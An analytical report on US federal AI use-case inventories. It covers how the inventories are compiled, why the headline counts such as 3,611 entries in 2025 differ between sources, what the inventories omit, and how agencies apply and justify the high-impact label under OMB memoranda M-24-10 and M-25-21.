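# Government AI inventories and dashboards: what they measure and what they miss

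## What these inventories are, and what there is to measure

An AI inventory is a structured, usually public list of the AI systems a government uses or plans to use. Many governments call it a register. The United States federal government compiles one every year. Its 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), up from 710 in the 2023 edition. Officials call each entry a use case, meaning one purpose for which an agency uses AI, so a single product may appear several times. Each entry consists of one agency's answers to a questionnaire from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies what to report.

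One 2025 entry covered the Hurricane Score, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019 on people living outside detention while the government processes their immigration cases. The software scored each person from one to five, and a higher score meant that the person might slip away and evade detection, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, classified the tool as high-impact, the US label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. DHS also conceded in the entry that a wrong score "might lead to stricter or more lenient" requirements for a person, as quoted in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026),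 which compares three years of entries.

From this one spreadsheet row, a citizen learns that the tool exists, who runs it, since when, and roughly what could go wrong. The form has no field for how many people ICE scored, how many of those with a five would have turned up to every appointment anyway, or how often an officer saw the score and did something else. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which lists every question, requires agencies to describe the data they used to evaluate a model, but not to report the result of the evaluation. In July 2026 DHS revised its inventory and moved the Hurricane Score to retired status. Outsiders could do little more than guess from the entry whether the tool had worked. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that her "guess" was that it had not helped ICE in the way the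 agency intended.

### Registers, dashboards and their readers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened some of the first municipal registers in 2020. By 2024, according to Das and colleagues, a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had found 69 active public repositories of government algorithms worldwide.

A register lists individual AI systems, while an adoption dashboard shows totals, such as how many tools, users or licences an agency has and how fast the number is rising. An agency may put both on one page. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page offers something of each, with one spreadsheet of individual use cases and another of estimated licence counts for common kinds of tool. Licence counts are easy to chart, but readers can learn very little from them about how AI is used in decisions about individual people.

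Anyone can download an agency's inventory as a spreadsheet from its AI page, though the page sometimes has an odd heading. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* page now uses "super intelligence" for what its own file still lists as artificial intelligence. The readers who leave a public record are mostly professionals. Trade reporters compare one version with the next, advocacy groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology look for missing safeguards, and academics link entries across years. Auditors read the inventories too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the early ones and told fifteen agencies to supply missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration called on that agency to classify its high-impact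 uses better, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported.

### The American rules, in order

President Trump created the duty to keep these inventories in December 2020, with Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government. The order did not cover independent regulatory agencies. Congress put the annual inventory into law in 2022, in section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act, part of that year's defence authorisation act. The law requires the director of OMB to issue instructions on what agencies collect and publish.

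The statute gave the inventory some protection from changes of president. President Biden repeated the inventory requirement in Executive Order 14110 in 2023. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, but the inventory continued.

OMB's 2024 memorandum M-24-10 tied the inventory to risk. Agencies had to label certain uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" and either manage them more strictly or shut them down. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) also required them to report on that risk management in the inventory. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept the annual inventory, covered the independent regulators that the 2020 order had left out, and merged the two labels into a single high-impact class. It also gave agencies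 365 days to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring and a route of appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer granted a written waiver.

The calendar for the 2025 edition slipped. OMB circulated a first set of instructions inside government on 27 June 2025, with a deadline of 4 November for agencies to submit and 2 December for them to publish, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. Then came a 43-day government shutdown, which the administration cited as its reason for the delay, as FedScoop (2026) reported. The final dates were these:

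| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Send the inventory to OMB, with a form certifying their use of common commercial AI |
| 28 January 2026 | Post the public version on their own websites |
| 3 April 2026 | Have the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI, and publish a summary of every waiver |

Not every agency met these deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its inventory on 10 February, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), and DHS posted its risk answers for high-impact systems in July, more than three months late. OMB combined the agencies' files into one on the code-sharing site GitHub, and most analysts work from that copy. It can differ from the agencies' own lists, which they may revise at any time.

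As of early December 2026, the press has not reported any guidance for the 2026 cycle. Guidance may still exist, because the public learned of the June 2025 instructions only when FedScoop obtained a copy. The statute and M-25-21 require agencies to compile a list either way, but outsiders do not know which questions agencies will have to answer this time, or by when.

### What stays off the list

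The inventory omits some AI uses by design. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, as well as basic and applied research. An agency must still list a research project if it aims to build a tool for the agency's own use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operation.

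Agencies may also report a use case to OMB but withhold it from the public, on grounds such as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. OMB forbids withholding merely to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, and if only some details are sensitive, agencies must publish the rest. The Department of Justice (2025) reports that it withheld some law-enforcement details from its 2024 inventory but tended to publish part of an entry rather than omit it entirely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more than half of the Internal Revenue Service's active uses in June 2025 (65 of 126) were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

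OMB's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. If a benefits office uses a fixed formula that wrongly cuts people off, the inventory leaves it out, however many people it harms. Even the agency concerned is not always clear about what counts as AI. Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026) reports that a spokesman for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said "AI" should not be used interchangeably with the department's Automated Decision Support system, which helps staff with disability claims. Yet Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) reports that the department lists the system in its 2025 inventory and describes it as machine learning. If the inventory entry is right, the system meets OMB's definition.

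### From inputs to outcomes

A disability claim helps show what such an inventory measures. The Social Security Administration runs a predictive model over new applications for disability benefits to find those where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get. According to an earlier inventory (Social Security Administration, 2024), the agency built the model's scores from the past application forms of millions of people. The selected applications go to the front of the queue, and an official then decides each claim.

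An agency could measure this arrangement at four points.

| Point | What it covers | In the disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff, data, licences | The past applications behind the model |
| Activity | How much the agency uses the tool | Claims scored and moved up the queue in a year |
| Process | Steps the agency takes to control the tool | A test before launch, training for officials, a route of appeal |
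| Outcomes | What happens to people as a result | The share of claims decided correctly, the length of the wait, who bears the mistakes |

A process measure records whether somebody took a step, and an outcome measure records what happened as a result. An agency may complete its impact assessment and train its staff but still refuse valid claims, while another may skip the paperwork and decide well. Nearly all of the inventory's questions about testing, monitoring and appeals measure process.

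Decision quality is one of the outcomes. It means how often and how well the decisions that people and software reach together match the law and the facts of the case. It differs from the software's own accuracy, as an invented example shows. A model flags 100 claims as likely approvals, but 10 of them are false positives, meaning they do not meet the legal test. (A false negative would be a strong claim that the model failed to flag and left in the slow queue.) Officials read the 100 files, catch six of the ten bad claims and approve the other four. They also wrongly refuse one of the 90 good claims. The office therefore makes five wrong decisions, compared with the model's 10 wrong flags.

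Suppose the same officials review the same 100 files with no flag attached, and they approve one bad claim and refuse five good ones. The difference between the two runs is the judgment effect, which is the change an AI output causes in how officials weigh evidence and decide. An accuracy figure for the software alone cannot show it. In this example, the flag made officials more lenient. Wrong refusals fell from five to one and wrong approvals rose from one to four, so total mistakes fell from six to five. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad one thinks it is to turn away a disabled person who qualifies, compared with paying someone who does not.

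The judgment effect therefore occurs between the tool's output and the outcome, and an agency can measure it only by comparing decisions made with and without the output. One reason to expect the effect to matter is people's well-documented tendency to defer to automated outputs, which analysts writing for Just Security pointed to in discussing an earlier DHS inventory. In M-25-21, OMB counts risk from AI whether or not the officials involved know how much the AI influenced them. A ranking tool can also shape results even if officials don't defer to it, because it determines, before any official opens a file, which files get a quick decision and which get a long look.

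Speed is the easiest outcome for agencies to show, but it is a poor measure of quality. A former VA claims rater told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that Automated Decision Support certainly let him process more claims, but that he often had to find what it had missed or fix a mistake. "I don't know that it's helped the quality," he said. His account covers only his own work, and rereading the decisions gives better evidence. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026) summarises an April 2026 review in which VA's inspector general reread automated decisions on benefits for the survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. Almost all of the decisions and notification letters had legal or procedural problems. Many of the problems concerned notices that the law requires, so the finding does not mean that nearly every family received the wrong amount.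 It is still evidence about the decisions themselves, and it came from an inspection, not the inventory.

### What the lists are for

The inventories were originally meant to improve transparency, help agencies coordinate their uses of AI and inform policy, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* traces another aim, fostering public trust while protecting privacy and civil rights, to the 2020 order. OMB also wants agencies to reuse one another's work. In M-25-21 it tells them to share custom-built code and models, and the inventory form has questions on whether a project includes such code and where to find it if it is open source. An official who wants a tool for sorting public complaints can look up who already has one. These purposes require a decent description of each system but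 not its error rate, so it would be unfair to fault an inventory for not reporting one.

The US form is also fairly detailed by international standards. Registers across 72 countries share a core of descriptive facts but rarely cover appeals, risks or outside evaluation, according to research that Das and colleagues cite. The US form covers all three for deployed high-impact systems, although the independent reviewer may work for the same agency.

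Two things complicate this defence. First, some agencies promise more than a catalogue. The health department, HHS, writes that its inventory "ensures transparency, accountability, and secure use of AI", so a reader may reasonably expect it to provide accountability. Second, OMB does ask agencies to measure performance, though not in the inventory. Under M-25-21, each chief AI officer must set up ways to measure and evaluate how well high-impact systems work over time. Each impact assessment must also state the expected benefit relative to the agency's existing way of doing the job, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. If agencies have followed the memorandum, they already have some evidence about performance on file. The public form has a field for whether they did the assessment, but none for what they found.

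## Checking what the headline count includes

The figure of 3,611 use cases for 2025 counts rows in a spreadsheet. A row may represent a tool that thousands of officials use every day or a plan still in procurement, and about one in eleven represents something an agency has already dropped. The total also depends on which version of the file someone counted, which is why published accounts of the increase differ so much.

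### One rise, two percentages

GovExec reported that the number of use cases grew by 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put the growth at 69%. Both calculations are correct, but they appear to use different counts for 2024. GovExec started from 1,757 entries, while 69% growth implies a start of about 2,133, the number of rows that Das and colleagues found.

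The lower figure seems to come from an early version of the 2024 file. A reposted news summary, *Federal AI use cases double in 2024, new report shows*, reports that OMB had posted 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on GitHub. Das and colleagues used the April 2026 version of the same repository. Agencies most likely submitted another 376 entries after the first release. If so, 69% is the better figure because it compares two full collections.

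The 2025 total can change in the same way. When GovExec reported it in April, OMB had last updated the combined file on the 14th. EPA has since replaced its February list with a spreadsheet dated 4 May.

The number of agencies also varies, because sources count different things. Brookings found 41 agencies that listed individual uses, and Das and colleagues found 45 in a separate file on everyday commercial tools. GovExec reports 56 "submitting agencies", which probably include some that sent OMB only a form or a notice, since an agency without any AI must still tell OMB so and post a statement on its website. The 3,611 rows come from the 41 agencies Brookings counted. Thirteen large agencies supplied 76% of those rows, and the 11 small agencies supplied only 60 rows in total.

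The earlier counts are even less consistent. GAO's December 2023 review counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022, but OMB's 2023 file lists only 710. Some of that drop may come from nonpublic entries that GAO could see. Whatever the cause, the common claim that federal AI use has grown fivefold since 2023 uses an unusually low year as its baseline.

Comparing the same agencies from year to year is cleaner. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the total number of AI use cases reported by 11 agencies nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024, from 571 to 1,110. The government-wide count tripled over the same year. Much of the difference must come from agencies that had reported little or nothing before.

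### What NASA did to the total

NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, a rise of roughly 2,260%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The percentage is large because NASA had listed only 18 the year before. Its 407 additional entries make up more than a quarter of the 1,478 that the government added.

NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425 in a year, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use of AI had not changed much. She said the new list included research and development work that NASA had not previously reported. By GAO's count, NASA had also been one of the two agencies with the most entries for fiscal 2022. The drop to 18 and the rise to 425 reflect changes in how NASA read the rules. The rules on research are hard to interpret, and a good deal of NASA's work could count as either exempt research or a tool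 for the agency's own use.

The Department of Energy may be a similar case. It reported 340 uses in 2025, up 330%, which implies about 79 the year before. In 2023 it attributed an earlier jump to a clarification of what counted as research and development, and its total then fell. Energy gave FedScoop no such explanation for 2025, so leaving it out of the sum tests how much the total depends on it but does not correct a known error.

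| What is compared | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 file with the 2025 file | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Later 2024 file with the 2025 file | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| The same, without NASA and Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

Even the lowest of these figures represents substantial growth. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the increase was probably due to better reporting, new uses, and NASA.

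Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, name NASA as the largest organisation in the US file, with 14.6% of the records. If that is a share of all 3,611 rows, NASA would have about 527 entries, 102 more than FedScoop reported. Retired entries could explain at most 18 of the difference, because OMB's rules count a use as retired only if the agency listed it the year before, and NASA had listed 18.

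The denominator is a more likely explanation. Das and colleagues note that 704 rows in the 2025 file have no identifier, and NASA's 425 rows are 14.6% of the 2,907 that do. Leaving out rows without identifiers could also explain why NASA ranks ahead of the health department, which has 447 rows, if many of the department's rows lack identifiers. If this reconstruction is right, NASA's count is 425 rows regardless of development stage, or just under 12% of the whole file.

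### Planned, piloted, deployed, retired

OMB has agencies put each AI use into one of four stages. Pre-deployment covers anything in development or acquisition, and a pilot is a deployment in a limited or test capacity. Deployed means the agency is actively authorising or using the tool, so a tool can count as deployed even if nobody has used it. Retired means the use was in last year's inventory and has since stopped. Agencies must list a retired use for one more year and may then drop it.

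FedScoop counted about 325 retired entries, roughly 9% of the 2025 total. Among entries that give a stage, Brookings found that nearly 60% were still in pre-deployment or pilot, which leaves about 40% for everything else. If the entries with no stage resemble the rest, the reporting agencies had somewhere between 1,100 and 1,450 AI uses fully in operation, depending on whether Brookings counted retired entries in its base. That range is well under half of the headline count, and it is a better answer to how many AI systems these agencies run.

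Changes in how agencies report a system's stage also make trends hard to follow. Agencies described the stage in their own words in 2023, then chose from five options in 2024 and four in 2025. Das and colleagues treated the 2024 stage called "implementation and assessment" as equivalent to a pilot. This is reasonable but inexact, because GAO describes that stage as functionality and security testing, which a system can go through before any official uses it.

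Following the same systems from year to year shows change better than comparing totals. Das and colleagues first linked entries with identical titles, then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, and checked the closest pairs by hand. This gave them 1,332 matched uses, meaning systems they could identify in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. That leaves 2,279 rows in the 2025 file with no known counterpart in 2024, and 801 rows from 2024 with none in 2025. The net gain of 1,478 is the difference between these two figures, so it doesn't show how many entries were added and dropped.

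Not all of the 801 unmatched entries are discontinued projects. An agency may have renamed or merged an entry, moved it to the separate file for commercial tools, or removed it because it no longer met the criteria. Das and colleagues do not call an unmatched entry new or discontinued. An agency that shuts down a system is supposed to list it once more as retired, but nobody can tell from the public file whether a row is missing because the agency broke that rule or because it changed the entry's title.

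For the matched uses the picture is clearer:

| Stage in 2024 | Matched uses | Deployed in 2025 | Retired in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 75 | 128 |
| Pilot | 171 | 51 | 29 |
| Deployed | 584 | 450 | 80 |

Agencies retired more of their planned systems than they put into service. Across all the matched uses, the number in deployment fell slightly, from 584 to 579, although another 33 of the systems deployed in 2024 have no usable stage in the 2025 file. The inventory grew overwhelmingly through rows that were new or could not be matched to earlier ones, and some of those, as at NASA, describe work that was already under way.

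### The everyday tools that count once

The most widely used AI in government hardly shows up in the headline count. OMB decided that agencies could not practically list every use of AI in ordinary commercial software, so it listed 20 common tasks that an agency may report just once each, however many offices do them. They include transcribing virtual meetings, sorting incoming email, writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, searching agency information and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. Agencies must still list any high-impact use separately.

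These answers are in a separate file and are not counted in the 3,611. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The act covers 24 agencies, so at least 19 did this, giving at least 190,000 people access. An agency could report its entire deployment by answering yes to a few questions.

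In 2024, agencies entered these tools as ordinary rows and marked whether each one matched any of 19 listed commercial tasks. Moving them out of the main file lowered the 2025 count by an unknown amount, while NASA's research raised it, so the 69% is the result of at least two reporting changes with opposite effects. Agencies also followed the new arrangement inconsistently. GovExec still found 102 entries in the 2025 inventory that ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot.

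In the commercial file, fourteen tasks appear on both years' lists, and the share of agencies reporting each of them rose. For summarising long reports, it went from 39.0% to 86.7%. Das and colleagues attribute some of this to real adoption and some to the format, since a single blanket yes takes much less effort than an entry for each use. They also point out that the change in format lost information. Of the 45 agencies in the file, 37 named Copilot, but none were asked on the form what data it handled or who checked its output.

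Agencies also differ in how finely they divide their AI uses into entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs has one entry for an ultrasound machine called the Vivid iq and another for the Vivid E80, E90 and E95. The Justice Department listed Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a commercial product, once for its firearms bureau and once for its liaison office with Interpol. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 file because two parts of the same department reported it. None of this breaks the rules, but it means that a department with 300 entries may not have more AI than one with 100.

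### What never reached the list

Omissions are harder to count than erroneous entries because they leave no row to inspect. Some are lawful, such as the omission of the Internal Revenue Service's sensitive and research uses. When an agency waives a safety practice for a use it keeps secret, OMB still requires it to publish how many such uses there are and how many requirements it waived for each, but not their names or purposes.

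Brookings also notes that the inventories do not account for any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the unit that the administration launched in early 2025 to attack waste and fraud with modern technology. DOGE is one of the administration's most prominent and disputed technology projects, but Brookings does not estimate the size of any omission.

The headline count also includes mistakes. GAO's 2023 review is the only broad check of accuracy, and it covers the early lists for fiscal 2022. Only five of the 20 inventories gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as a missing stage of development, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. These findings are dated, because OMB has since rewritten the form twice and agencies now leave far fewer required answers blank.

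In its 2025 review, GAO looked for duplicate and missing entries, among other steps, and judged the data from the 11 agencies it covered reliable enough for "a general overview of the number and type" of uses. Checking the submitted data can catch duplicates and obvious gaps, but to find a tool that an agency never reported, an auditor needs another record to compare with the list.

GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, draws on records from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which had published no AI inventory before 2026. SBA officials believed they had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023, although the agency had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. They missed the tool because they had not asked anyone outside the chief information officer's office.

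In 2024 the SBA asked more widely and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. The SBA then paused all its AI in March 2025, and published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline. It listed seven uses, all with operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that these were early projects with no end users yet. Readers could not have noticed that the 21 earlier uses were missing, because they had never been in a public list.

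GAO recommended that the SBA document who is responsible for the inventory and how they should compile it, and the SBA agreed. But in September 2026 the agency's inspector general found that the new inventory still lacked a pilot using software from the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA had signed the $300,000 contract in January, according to FedScoop. In a July news release, SBA (2026) promoted the software as a way to flag anomalies and find signs of coordinated schemes, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the omission.

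The SBA has a partial excuse for the omission, since it signed the contract after OMB's December deadline for submissions. But OMB counts a use from the acquisition stage and encourages agencies to keep their public lists current, and the SBA posted its list two months after signing the contract. The SBA and its inspector general also disagree about whether the pilot is high-impact. A reporter could have found the project in the contracting records months before the inspector general wrote about it, so those records are a good place to start checking for suspected gaps.

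The SBA is a small agency, and its failures can't be used to estimate how much the whole government misses. But its 2021 omission happened because the people compiling the list asked only their own office, and a larger department with dozens of bureaus could easily make the same mistake. GAO has not published a comparable search of other agencies' records.

### Looking for AI in what governments publish

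Outsiders can also look for AI use without asking the agencies. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese government-related sources and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates what fraction of a text an AI wrote. Documents from 2021, before chatbots were common, served as the baseline and scored close to zero. By 2026 the average flagged fraction was 5% for the American sources, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%, and 7% for the Chinese ones. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

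The two American sources with the highest scores were *Military Review*, an Army journal, at 10%, and the news pages of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at 8%. Both belong to the Defense Department, which the inventory does not cover, so the method found signs of AI-written text that the inventory would miss. The method also measures how much text AI produced, whereas an agency reports using AI for first drafts with a single "yes" on the commercial form.

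The evidence is still thin. The 2026 sample included only 13 DARPA documents, and the interval around DARPA's score runs from zero to 20%. The detector found no signal in the White House science office's documents, but the sample had only five for that year. *Military Review* prints essays, so its score may reflect how its contributors write more than how the Army works. Detectors can fail on paraphrased text, and this one cannot distinguish drafting from editing. Pangram's maker helped fund the study, although Atkinson and O'Bryan chose the program because independent evaluations had rated it the strongest commercial detector.

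They suggest running the same test every month on a fixed set of sources and using changes in the scores to decide where to look next, for instance in procurement records. This could give a researcher a reason to question an agency that reports no AI writing tools. The method could not find a fraud model or a benefits score, which may never add text to a public document.

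## Checking which systems are labelled high-impact

On OMB's 2025 inventory form, agencies label each use "high-impact", "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", or "not high-impact". They must answer the form's questions about risk only for high-impact uses they have already deployed. They must give a written reason for choosing "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", but not for choosing "not high-impact".

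Brookings counted 445 high-impact entries in the 2025 file, or 12.3% of the total. Based on percentages that Das and colleagues report, about 227 of these were in deployment, so agencies had to answer the risk questions for only about one in sixteen of all entries.

Agencies decide for themselves which AI uses to label high-impact. OMB's memo M-25-21 requires each agency's chief AI officer to set up a process for making these decisions and to track the results, but no one outside the agency has to approve them. Anyone checking a label has to start from the test the agency should have applied, and published descriptions of that test conflict.

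### The test before and after April 2025

The 2024 memorandum contained both "control or significantly influence" and "principal basis", in different places, and accounts of it differ. Brookings writes that the Biden administration covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and that the Trump administration changed this to uses that are "the principal basis" for them. Das and colleagues say the principal-basis test applied in both years.

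OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10, defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or entity. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights or privacy, on equal opportunities such as housing and jobs, or on access to critical government services. The definition of safety-impacting AI also required the output to be a principal basis for a decision or action. An appendix listed activities for which agencies had to presume that AI was rights-impacting or safety-impacting if they used it to "control or significantly influence" the outcome.

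The two thresholds applied in sequence. If a tool significantly influenced parole decisions, for example, the agency had to presume that it affected rights. The tool was exempt from the extra safeguards only if the chief AI officer concluded, from a documented risk assessment of that particular system, that its output was not a principal basis for the decision.

In M-25-21, OMB kept the principal-basis test in the definition of high-impact AI and added it to the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Agencies now presume high impact only where AI "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in a listed category. Read literally, the presumption covers only uses that already meet half of the definition. An official who thinks a tool merely informs a decision can conclude that the list doesn't apply, choose "not high-impact" and give no reason.

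| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test in the definition | A principal basis | A principal basis |
| Who must feel the effect | For rights, a specific individual or entity | No such limit |
| Harm to climate or environment | Named | Not named |
| When the presumed list applies | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI serves as a principal basis |
| Length of the list | 14 safety and 14 rights purposes | 15 categories |
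| Who can rebut the presumption | The chief AI officer only, with a risk assessment | An appropriate official, in writing to the chief AI officer |
| When OMB sees the rebuttal | Within 30 days | On request |

The last row is based on the body of M-25-21, but a summary table at the end of the memorandum lists these determinations among the items agencies must report directly to OMB.

Dropping the reference to a specific individual could widen the rule to cover tools that affect many people at once. But the 2025 list no longer includes elections, emotion detection, student monitoring or child-protection decisions. Agencies must still apply the definition to uses that are not on the list, and the definition still includes access to education.

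Both texts also use the phrase "a principal basis", whereas Brookings writes "the principal basis". An output can be one of several principal bases, so an official who reads the phrase as "the principal basis" will exclude many more tools than the rule does. A 2025 OMB footnote gives such narrow readings some support by acknowledging that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. The same passage allows agencies to find a use high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

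OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on the draft of M-24-10, rejected both an exhaustive list of consequential decisions and a set of risk tiers like the European Union's, either of which would have been simpler. Officials argued that risk depends heavily on context and that no list could be complete. That is reasonable, but the decision leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever fills in the form.

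### Keeping the label but skipping the duties

An agency can label a use high-impact and still avoid some of the safeguards. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement after determining in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must tell OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. In late 2023, some commenters on OMB's draft feared that these officers would have too much discretion. OMB responded in the final memorandum by requiring the yearly certification and a public summary of each waiver, and M-25-21 keeps both requirements.

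The chief AI officer must personally decide whether to waive a safeguard, but an "appropriate agency official" can remove the high-impact label, and with it every safeguard, by written notice. The chief AI officer can overrule that official but does not have to approve the change first. Someone with a borderline tool would therefore find it easier to contest the label than to ask for a waiver. The 2025 inventory has no column for waivers, so a reader who wants to compare the two routes has to look for each agency's separate summary.

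Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. In its July 2026 revision, DHS moved an ICE tool for capturing and analysing licence plates back to the pilot stage and removed the answers about the tool's safeguards. FedScoop reported that DHS had listed the tool as operational since September 2025 and gave no reason for the change.

### Following the same systems into 2025

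Between 2024 and 2025, the number of AI uses in the top class rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of the fall comes from NASA's newly reported research. Without NASA's 425 entries, the 2025 share could be as high as 14%.

The Department of Veterans Affairs supplied 215 of the 445 high-impact entries. It labelled well over half of its own entries high-impact, compared with about 7% for the rest of the government. This is largely because the department runs hospitals, and the list of uses presumed to be high-impact covers diagnosis, treatment and the medical functions of devices.

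Finding out whether agencies applied the new test more loosely requires tracking individual systems, which Brookings and Das et al. both tried to do.

| | Das and colleagues | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and found again in 2025 | 272 | 207 |
| Kept the top label | 228 | 175 |
| Lost it | 44 | 32 |
| Share that kept it | 84% | 85% |

The counts differ because Brookings matched entries by agency and name, while Das and colleagues used looser matching that also found systems agencies had renamed. The extra matches hardly change the share of systems that lost the high-impact label, which is about one in six in both analyses.

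Both totals leave out systems that nobody could trace from 2024 to 2025. If the two sets of researchers counted the 2024 labels in the same way, 79 of the 351 uses have no known counterpart in 2025, so nobody can tell whether their labels changed.

Of the 44 uses that lost the label in the larger set, 16 became "presumed high-impact but not high-impact" and 28 became "not high-impact". Agencies gave no reason for 18 of those 28, including all of those from Veterans Affairs. On the form, OMB requires a reason only for the "presumed" class. At most 26 of the 44 therefore have any explanation, which fits Brookings' finding that agencies gave the principal-basis test as their reason in more than half of its cases.

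Brookings also found eight uses that gained the label, some in health-care billing and diagnosis. Most systems kept their previous status under the new wording. But this evidence covers only systems that agencies had already assessed under the stricter 2024 presumption, so it can't show how many newer tools would have carried a label under the old rules.

Agencies kept reclassifying systems after OMB published the file. Das and colleagues, drawing on FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, report that after the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, Veterans Affairs completed its answers for most uses and moved the others into classes that required no answers. In July, DHS downgraded a Customs and Border Protection tool for travellers' mobile identity checks without giving a reason, and deleted the risk answers it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center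 for Democracy & Technology called it perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set", because the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence. The same revision moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool into the high-impact class.

### The reasons agencies give

The 2025 file has 110 entries classed as "presumed high-impact but not high-impact". DHS listed 46 such uses in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), and the Justice Department has 32. If the DHS figure is the same in the combined file, these two departments, both with large law-enforcement arms, account for about 70% of the class.

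The Justice Department gives the same reason for all 32 of its entries, in a sentence that begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" and then restates the definition. The sentence doesn't cover what the tool produces, who reads the output or what else they consult. One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching public records. The department described its outputs identically in 2024 and 2025, but moved it from rights-impacting to the "presumed" class. The department left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025.

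M-25-21 requires a public summary of each individual determination and its justification, although OMB also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. A sentence that would fit any tool does not usefully meet that requirement, even if the department has fuller reasoning in its internal files.

Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among the 109 justifications (one entry has none) and suggest that many agencies assessed broad types of use rather than individual uses. The Justice Department's 32 entries account for most of the repetition, since the other 77 justifications include 68 distinct texts. Other agencies mostly gave specific reasons, though a specific reason can still be weak. In several entries, the Energy Department says the impact is still undetermined, which is a reason to postpone the answer rather than to answer no.

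ICE's Enforcement and Removal Operations officers use ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a Palantir tool, to pull information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS holds that it isn't high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". That reason is specific but open to dispute, since officers who are trying to find someone need to know where to go. Whether the address is a principal basis for a visit depends on what else the officers check before they set out, which the quoted reason doesn't cover.

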